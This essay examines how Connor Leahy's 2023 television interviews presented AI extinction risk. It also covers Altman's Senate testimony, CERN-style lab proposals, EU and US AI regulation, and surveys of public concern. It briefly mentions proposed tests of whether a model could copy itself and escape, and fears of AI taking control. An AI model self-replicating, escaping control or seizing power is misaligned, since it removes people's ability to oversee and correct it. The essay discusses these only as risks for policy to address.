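The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows how close the senators came to Leahy's question. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, read out Altman's 2015 line about the threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that employment was surely not Altman's worst fear and that Altman "never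 told us what his worst fear actually is".

Blumenthal gave Altman a chance to respond. Altman, who was under oath, said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which he said could happen in many ways. He did not mention extinction or give a probability, and Blumenthal did not press him for one.

Altman said more about the second half of Leahy's question, what to do. He suggested that the government license and test models above a certain level of capability. Later in the hearing he proposed a new agency to issue the licences, and tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. Leahy had complained on CNN that there were no audits and no licensing, and the head of OpenAI was asking for both. Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

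Amanpour played her July panel a clip of Altman's testimony. Leahy agreed with Altman's words and thanked him for being "unusually clear", clearer than any 1970s oil executive had been about the climate. But he said the thing to do with powerful people was "to watch the hands, not the mouth", and asked why Altman kept building AI if he was so worried. Leahy had asked several lab heads the same question and admitted he did not know what they were thinking. Perhaps they thought the danger was smaller, or not yet close.

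Leahy's advice still looks sound. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a day in September 2026 when OpenAI presented a range of more autonomous products and the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings. Altman was delaying the company's stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

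Anthropic later stated the risk more bluntly in a leaked prospectus, warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Securities law gives companies a strong reason to disclose such risks, because investors can sue over those a prospectus leaves out. It also encourages companies to list every risk they can think of, so the warning shows that Anthropic takes the possibility seriously enough to disclose it, but not how likely the company thinks it is.

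### A CERN for AI

Amanpour said CERN's scientists work "in sort of an island, not in the public" until they have the right results. Leahy said he would "absolutely love" something similar for AI, especially AGI research, but that smaller applications could stay in private hands.

The real CERN is a strange model for this. Its member states pay according to their national income and govern it through a council, arrangements that would transfer well enough. But its founding convention requires it to publish its results, whereas a laboratory for dangerous AI would have to guard its models' weights closely. CERN also has no legal monopoly, and other countries are free to build a giant particle collider but mostly don't because of the cost.

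Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis worked out the idea in an October 2023 paper, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Miotti had worked on policy at Conjecture and founded ControlAI, which Leahy later joined. Under their proposal, member states would jointly fund one highly secure laboratory that put safety first, and ban advanced AI development everywhere else. They would share the benefits, and companies could still make narrow AI for particular tasks. Without the ban, the consortium would be one more competitor in the race, but the paper expressly leaves aside whether such a ban is politically feasible and how to enforce it.

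Durbin had raised the difficulty in May, when he said that governments were involved in nuclear research from the first day, but that AI was an innovation that "doesn't necessarily have a boundary", and that an American agency could do nothing about systems from abroad. The founders of a single AI laboratory would also have to close down a profitable industry first, which the founders of CERN did not. The laboratory would give a great deal of power to whoever controlled it, and its scientists would still have to solve alignment, though with more time and no rival to beat.

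At the same hearing Marcus also called for "something like CERN", but he meant a neutral international body for safety research, without a monopoly on building AI. Altman preferred the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities but does not run them. He thought the United States could set standards that other countries would have to follow, because so few companies make the necessary chips. An inspectorate would require much less of governments than MAGIC would, and would provide some of the verification that the pause lacked.

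No government has adopted the exclusive laboratory that Leahy welcomed, and in late 2026 the strongest systems still come from competing companies. The European Commission borrowed the name in February 2025, when it described its planned AI "gigafactories", which are large computing centres, as akin to a CERN for AI. But these are meant to help European companies and scientists train very large models, so they add competitors. The United States and China have so far cooperated on something far smaller, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay.

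### Sandwiches and the law

Leahy said "there's currently more regulation on selling a sandwich to the public" than on building potentially god-like intelligence. The comparison was fair for opening a sandwich shop and starting a training run. In Britain, where he was speaking, a new sandwich shop has to register with the local council 28 days before it opens, admit inspectors and label its allergens. In May 2023, a company could begin the largest training run in history without telling anyone.

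He then overstated his case, saying that "there is nothing" and that no one could stop a company from releasing its work. But at the end of March, Italy's data protection authority had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy until four days before the broadcast.

Marietje Schaake, the next guest, disputed that AI was "entirely a lawless space". She said that discrimination by an AI system is still illegal. Fortune reported that American agencies took the same position that month, promising to act against AI products that broke existing civil rights and consumer law. But these laws apply once somebody uses a system and it harms somebody else, whereas Leahy was talking about building one. Schaake also conceded that people might never learn that a system had wronged them, because companies keep its inner workings secret.

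Her other example was the EU's AI Act, which she said was in the "final stages" of negotiation. This was optimistic, since the European Parliament had not yet voted on its own version and the law came into force only in August 2024. As she described it, the Act regulated uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Negotiators later added duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, regardless of how the models are used, and this is the part of the Act that addresses Leahy's concern.

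Those duties have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Outside estimates put GPT-4 above that threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can restrict or recall a model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can show that they comply by following an official code of practice, which lists loss of control among the risks to assess. The EU's job-screening rules, which Schaake held up as an example, have been postponed to December 2027, as the *National Law Review* reported in July 2026.

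The United States has no comparable federal law. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The White House (2026) has since proposed a national policy framework, which was not law as of July. Instead of a law, Washington has the Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that six companies signed on 29 September 2026. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but Kanchwala (2026) pointed out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules.

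The binding American rules come from the states. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and not to punish whistleblowers. Penalties reach $1 million per violation, a small sum for these companies. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, is due to take effect in January 2027.

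Europe now regulates AI roughly as strictly as it regulates sandwiches. A developer there must register its most powerful models, and officials can take a dangerous one off the market, much as they can close a filthy kitchen. California can demand paperwork and fine a company that fails to produce it, but nobody in the United States has to approve a frontier model before a company trains or releases it. Amodei's proposed law would fill that gap, but *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that it has been poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised comprehensive legislation, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass.

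## How the programme presented extinction to a general audience, and with what effect

Amanpour began the May programme by asking whether AI was "a major threat to humanity or a world saving breakthrough", according to the PBS transcript. She introduced Leahy as an expert but relied on Hinton's authority for the idea of extinction. She first asked whether Leahy shared Hinton's worries, then used Hinton's words in her second question. Leahy also relied on Hinton, calling him "the closest we have to Einstein" in AI and ending the interview by citing Hinton's change of mind about how soon the danger might come.

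This was a sensible way to introduce an unfamiliar guest with an alarming opinion, but it made Leahy's "quite likely" sound like the view of the field. Amanpour never asked how he had reached that estimate or who disagreed. Later that year, a survey asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives the median answer as 5 per cent and the mean as 16.2 per cent.

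Amanpour was at her best when she admitted, "This is the bit that I don't understand," and asked how the human beings who make the hardware could not know how it works. She pressed the point, and Leahy explained it in terms of bacteria and knobs. She was less persistent about how AI would kill everyone. She asked for an explanation in "layman's terms" but moved on without an answer.

Amanpour then spoke up for people "who are not critics of this", asking whether AI could end the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, and then world hunger. Leahy said current systems couldn't, but he would expect a system superior to people in every respect to solve problems people can't. Neither of them pointed out that this was the same kind of system he had just warned about, so viewers could easily have thought the promise and the threat came from two different technologies.

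### The steam engine

Amanpour raised the subject of jobs by asking for AI's "main positive" and observing that, to many people, efficiency means replacing humans. Leahy said that better tools always replace some people and that "new jobs are created until they are not". He said the steam engine did the heavy lifting and left people more time to think, write and speak, but asked, if machines also did "all the talking and all of the thinking, well, what's left?" He added that current tools such as GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code, aid people rather than replace them.

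He made the argument more carefully on the July panel, after Amanpour played a clip of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, predicting that new jobs would replace old ones as long as people learned new skills. Leahy answered that every economy has bottlenecks, and that when machines removed one in the past, the work they still couldn't do became more valuable. Steam ended the shortage of raw energy, which made planning and invention worth more, and the PC ended the shortage of routine calculation, once done by people whose job title was "computer". But people do a finite number of things, he said, and if machines do all of them better and more cheaply, the market will choose the machines.

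The computer scientist Wendy Hall replied that new technology has historically created jobs as well as displacing people, but this didn't answer Leahy, who had just explained why that pattern might end. She did better when she predicted a four-day week with more time for caring work, and doubted that the British would accept robots looking after the elderly as readily as the Japanese. People who want a human to do a job may not accept a machine just because it is cheaper. Leahy's argument also depends on machines being plentiful. While they are scarce, it can pay to use them where they are most valuable and leave other work to people, though perhaps at miserable wages.

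### Guests in turn, guests together

Leahy and Schaake did not speak to each other on the May programme. Schaake disputed both the term "god-like" and the claim that there was no law, but only after Leahy's interview had ended and he could no longer answer. Amanpour did not point out the disagreement, and she had also let her two questions about Conjecture's work go unanswered. She had only a few minutes per guest and could not follow up on everything, but this meant that the strongest claims of the evening went unchallenged while Leahy was in the studio.

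Amanpour told Schaake that it "just sounds absurd" for serious people to be talking about the end of the human race. She then turned to the threat to democracy "in the meantime", describing a Republican attack ad made with AI, and fake news anchors praising Venezuela's economy. She closed with Oppenheimer's remark about "technically sweet" ideas, called it a very dangerous pattern to follow, and asked Yo-Yo Ma about his "antidote to this craziness". The comparison with the bomb works as a warning about scientists who build first and think later, but it misrepresents the danger Leahy had in mind. He feared AI that its makers could not control, whereas the bomb did what its makers designed it to do.

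The producers opened the edition of 27 July with a clip in which Amanpour asked, "Are people playing with fire?" and Leahy answered, "Absolutely. Without a doubt." The full PBS transcript shows that he was talking about faked voices. Amanpour had just played a joke from the podcast *Pod Save America*, whose hosts had simulated Joe Biden's voice, and Leahy went on to explain that a criminal could copy anyone's voice from 15 seconds of audio and ring their grandparents for money. He might well have given the same answer about superintelligence, but the clip left out this context, and anyone who remembered him from May would have assumed he meant extinction.

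Amanpour promised to "separate the hysteria from the hyperbole from the facts" and asked each panellist what kept them awake. Leahy named AI taking control. Nina Schick described how deeply AI would change work and society. Priya Lakhani, who ran an education technology company, feared disinformation, but worried more that people would fail to use AI for tasks such as spotting cancer. Hall worried that a small group of mostly male "tech bros" was designing systems for everyone else.

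The programme treated extinction as one worry among several, and speakers also used the word "existential" for other dangers. When Hall warned about fake news in the coming elections, Amanpour called the survival of democracy "the most existential threat, beyond the elimination of the species". Later in the hour her colleague Hari Sreenivasan said that journalism faced "an existential crisis", by which he meant layoffs and misinformation. Hall complained that the conversation would be terrifying people. Amanpour admitted to being "a little scared", and soon afterwards said she had to "move on to the positive". When she asked Leahy about people who fall in love with chatbots, he said he thought they wanted to end on something positive and asked why she was calling on him.

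On the July panel, unlike in the May interview, knowledgeable people disagreed with Leahy to his face. But he had much less opportunity to explain himself, so a viewer would have learned more about his argument from the May interview.

### Hinton's own account and the one-sentence statement

Hinton appeared on the programme a week after Leahy. In PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), he told Sreenivasan that he used "existential threat" only for the chance that machines become more intelligent than people and take control. He said losing jobs to AI would be great "in a decent society", but in this one it might make the rich richer and the poor poorer. He wanted governments to treat unlabelled AI videos like counterfeit money, with ten years in jail for making one.

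Hinton also thought the largest danger might be the easiest one to cooperate on. No country wants a superintelligence to take over, just as neither side in the Cold War wanted a nuclear war. Cooperation against fake videos is harder because some politicians would be happy to use them. This view of extinction risk is more hopeful than anything viewers had heard from Leahy, but it assumes that governments recognise the danger before one of them decides it can win the race safely. Hinton gave no odds. He compared predicting the future to looking into fog that becomes a wall at about five years, and thought it foolish to be either optimistic or pessimistic.

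On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a 22-word sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, as Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. Leahy also signed, according to The Decoder's *Existential risk AI elite calls for global prioritization of AI risks*.

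Many of these people had not signed the March letter, including Altman, who thought it lacked technical detail about where to pause. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that the new statement, at 22 words, hardly included more. It was deliberately short. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the *New York Times* that a long menu of remedies "dilutes the message". The statement was easy to sign because it committed nobody to stopping anything. Still, four weeks after Amanpour had called such talk absurd-sounding, the heads of three leading AI companies had signed it. The statement gives no probability, so they were not agreeing that extinction was "quite likely".

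### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

The statement made the objection that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms much more prominent. The linguist Emily Bender tweeted that "AI bros" were screaming about a monster to distract everyone from data theft, energy use, bias and polluted information. The Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) quotes her and reports a related suspicion that industry leaders exaggerate the threat to seem both powerful and responsible. That June, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial calling "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive, which *Big bang, low bar* cites as an example of critics who want the subject set aside.

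The objection combines several claims. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines whether extinction talk caused the effects critics attribute to it, and whether those effects draw attention away from current harms. Critics say, for example, that extinction talk feeds hype and investment. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment made people worry about extinction. It concedes that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could well be a distraction, as could warnings that explicitly play down present harms.

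Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such narratives affect individuals. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI catastrophe, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not tone. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

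The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reliably reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which participants consistently considered more likely than catastrophe. One result in the second experiment suggested distraction, as people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference was just short of significance after correction for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment found no such drop.

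This is good evidence that people can worry about two things at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it is weaker evidence about institutions, because a regulator has a limited budget and a parliament has limited time, even if a citizen's concern has no such limit. An experiment with headlines can't measure the effect of those limits. The conversation kept moving the other way, from extinction to more familiar concerns, both on Amanpour's programme and in the Senate hearing where Blumenthal turned Altman's warning about humanity's existence into one about jobs.

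### What viewers took away

Nobody appears to have tested Leahy's interview on an audience. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of existential risks, ran the closest study in April 2023, just before the broadcast. It showed each of seven articles and videos to 50 Americans. Before and after, it asked them to list three events that might cause human extinction within a century, to estimate the probability that AI would cause it, and to rate their concern from 0 to 10.

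One item was a CNN interview with Stuart Russell about pausing AI experiments. Awareness rose in 48 per cent of those who watched it, meaning that AI appeared on their list for the first time or moved up it. Their mean estimate of the chance of extinction rose by 9 percentage points and their concern by 1.5 points. The median estimate moved much less than it did for some other items, so large increases by a few people may account for much of the 9-point rise. A Fox News article about Hinton's "not inconceivable" remark, which Amanpour quoted to Leahy, had smaller effects. Awareness rose in about 30 per cent of its readers, while their mean estimate rose by about 4 points and their concern by 0.9.

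The Observatory thinks trust explains much of the difference, since over 80 per cent of participants trusted CNN to some degree and only 55 per cent of those who read the Fox article trusted Fox. That may be right, but with 50 people per item, the margin of error on a figure like 48 per cent is about 14 points either way. The study also had no control group, and people who have just watched a video about AI and human extinction will naturally think of AI when asked about human extinction, whether or not the video persuaded them. It measured answers only immediately afterwards, so it can't show whether anyone still felt the same a week later.

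Kestin and Soares found a similar pattern in March 2026 at a Harvard event where Soares, the president of MIRI, argued that superintelligence would kill everyone and Kestin put counterarguments to him on stage. The median estimate of the 89 people who answered both surveys rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent. Of the 15 who knew little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Most of a television audience would also know little about the subject, so this suggests that an interview like Leahy's could change viewers' minds. But the newcomers at Harvard had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and this study had no control group either.

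The Observatory's question about extinction events is more useful as a record of what people believed before anyone showed them anything. In December 2022, 6.9 per cent mentioned AI, and in April 2023, 12.3 per cent did. The Observatory called this growth of 178 per cent, but it is 78 per cent: the new figure is 178 per cent *of* the old one. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* brings the series up to date:

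| Survey | Share naming AI unprompted |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| 2026 | 34% |

The figure rose by only three points in the year after April 2023, which included Leahy's interview, Hinton's warnings, the one-sentence statement and the Senate hearing. A rise that small could easily be chance in samples of about 300. The rise in 2026 was much larger, and the Observatory thinks that faster progress in AI and a "rogue AI summer", with heavy media attention, may have caused it. If so, what AI systems did may have made more of an impression than what experts said about them. Otto, who posts the surveys for the Observatory, calls the method rough and doesn't think a single figure means much alone. The participants come from an online panel, so "the US public" in the post's title is too broad.

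People can also name a danger without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Messages about jobs and children did best, and extinction came last of six themes. The paper suggests that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike any they have experienced. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when there was news of suicides linked to chatbots.

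By this measure, the steam engine may have been the most effective thing Leahy talked about. However, the method ranks messages against each other, so even the lowest-ranked one could still move some people. ControlAI, the group Leahy now works for, says it has helped people send over 195,000 messages urging their representatives to ban superintelligence. So the theme that tested worst has still mobilised people, though they are probably an unusual minority and some may have written more than once.

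### "Doom trolling"

Three years after Leahy's first appearance, the same programme broadcast an attack on warnings like his. In PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026), the Georgetown computer scientist Cal Newport accused AI companies, above all OpenAI and Anthropic, of frightening the public about their own products. He suggested that this makes the technology seem more important, attracts engineers and invites regulation that smaller rivals can't afford. But he thought the companies did it mainly because people in Silicon Valley talk this way among themselves and don't notice how strange it sounds elsewhere.

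In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport argues that either the companies believe their warnings, in which case they must stop building and "apply every resource at their disposal" to stopping the other labs, or they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" for the benefit of shareholders. A company might reply that more reckless rivals would carry on without it. Newport answers that no principle of product safety lets a firm sell something harmful because someone else will. That's a strong answer about products already on sale, but it doesn't show that one company's withdrawal would make anyone safer.

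Newport's charge fitted Leahy a little in May 2023. He ran a company with investors and products, public alarm could bring money to its field, and a pause on the largest training runs would probably have hurt its bigger competitors more. But Newport's complaint is about people who warn of a machine while building it, and Leahy was asking other companies to stop building theirs. He has since given up the company to campaign for a ban, which is more or less what Newport says a sincere believer must do. In August 2026 he was on television again for ControlAI, in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*.

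Newport's other complaint, that these warnings make people miserable, is harder for Leahy to answer, because his sincerity doesn't make viewers less frightened. Newport cites people who have written to him, which can't show how common such distress is, and if the danger is real, some fear is appropriate. But in May 2023 Leahy told viewers that extinction was quite likely and then proposed steps that only governments and AI companies could take, whereas ControlAI at least gives viewers a letter to send.
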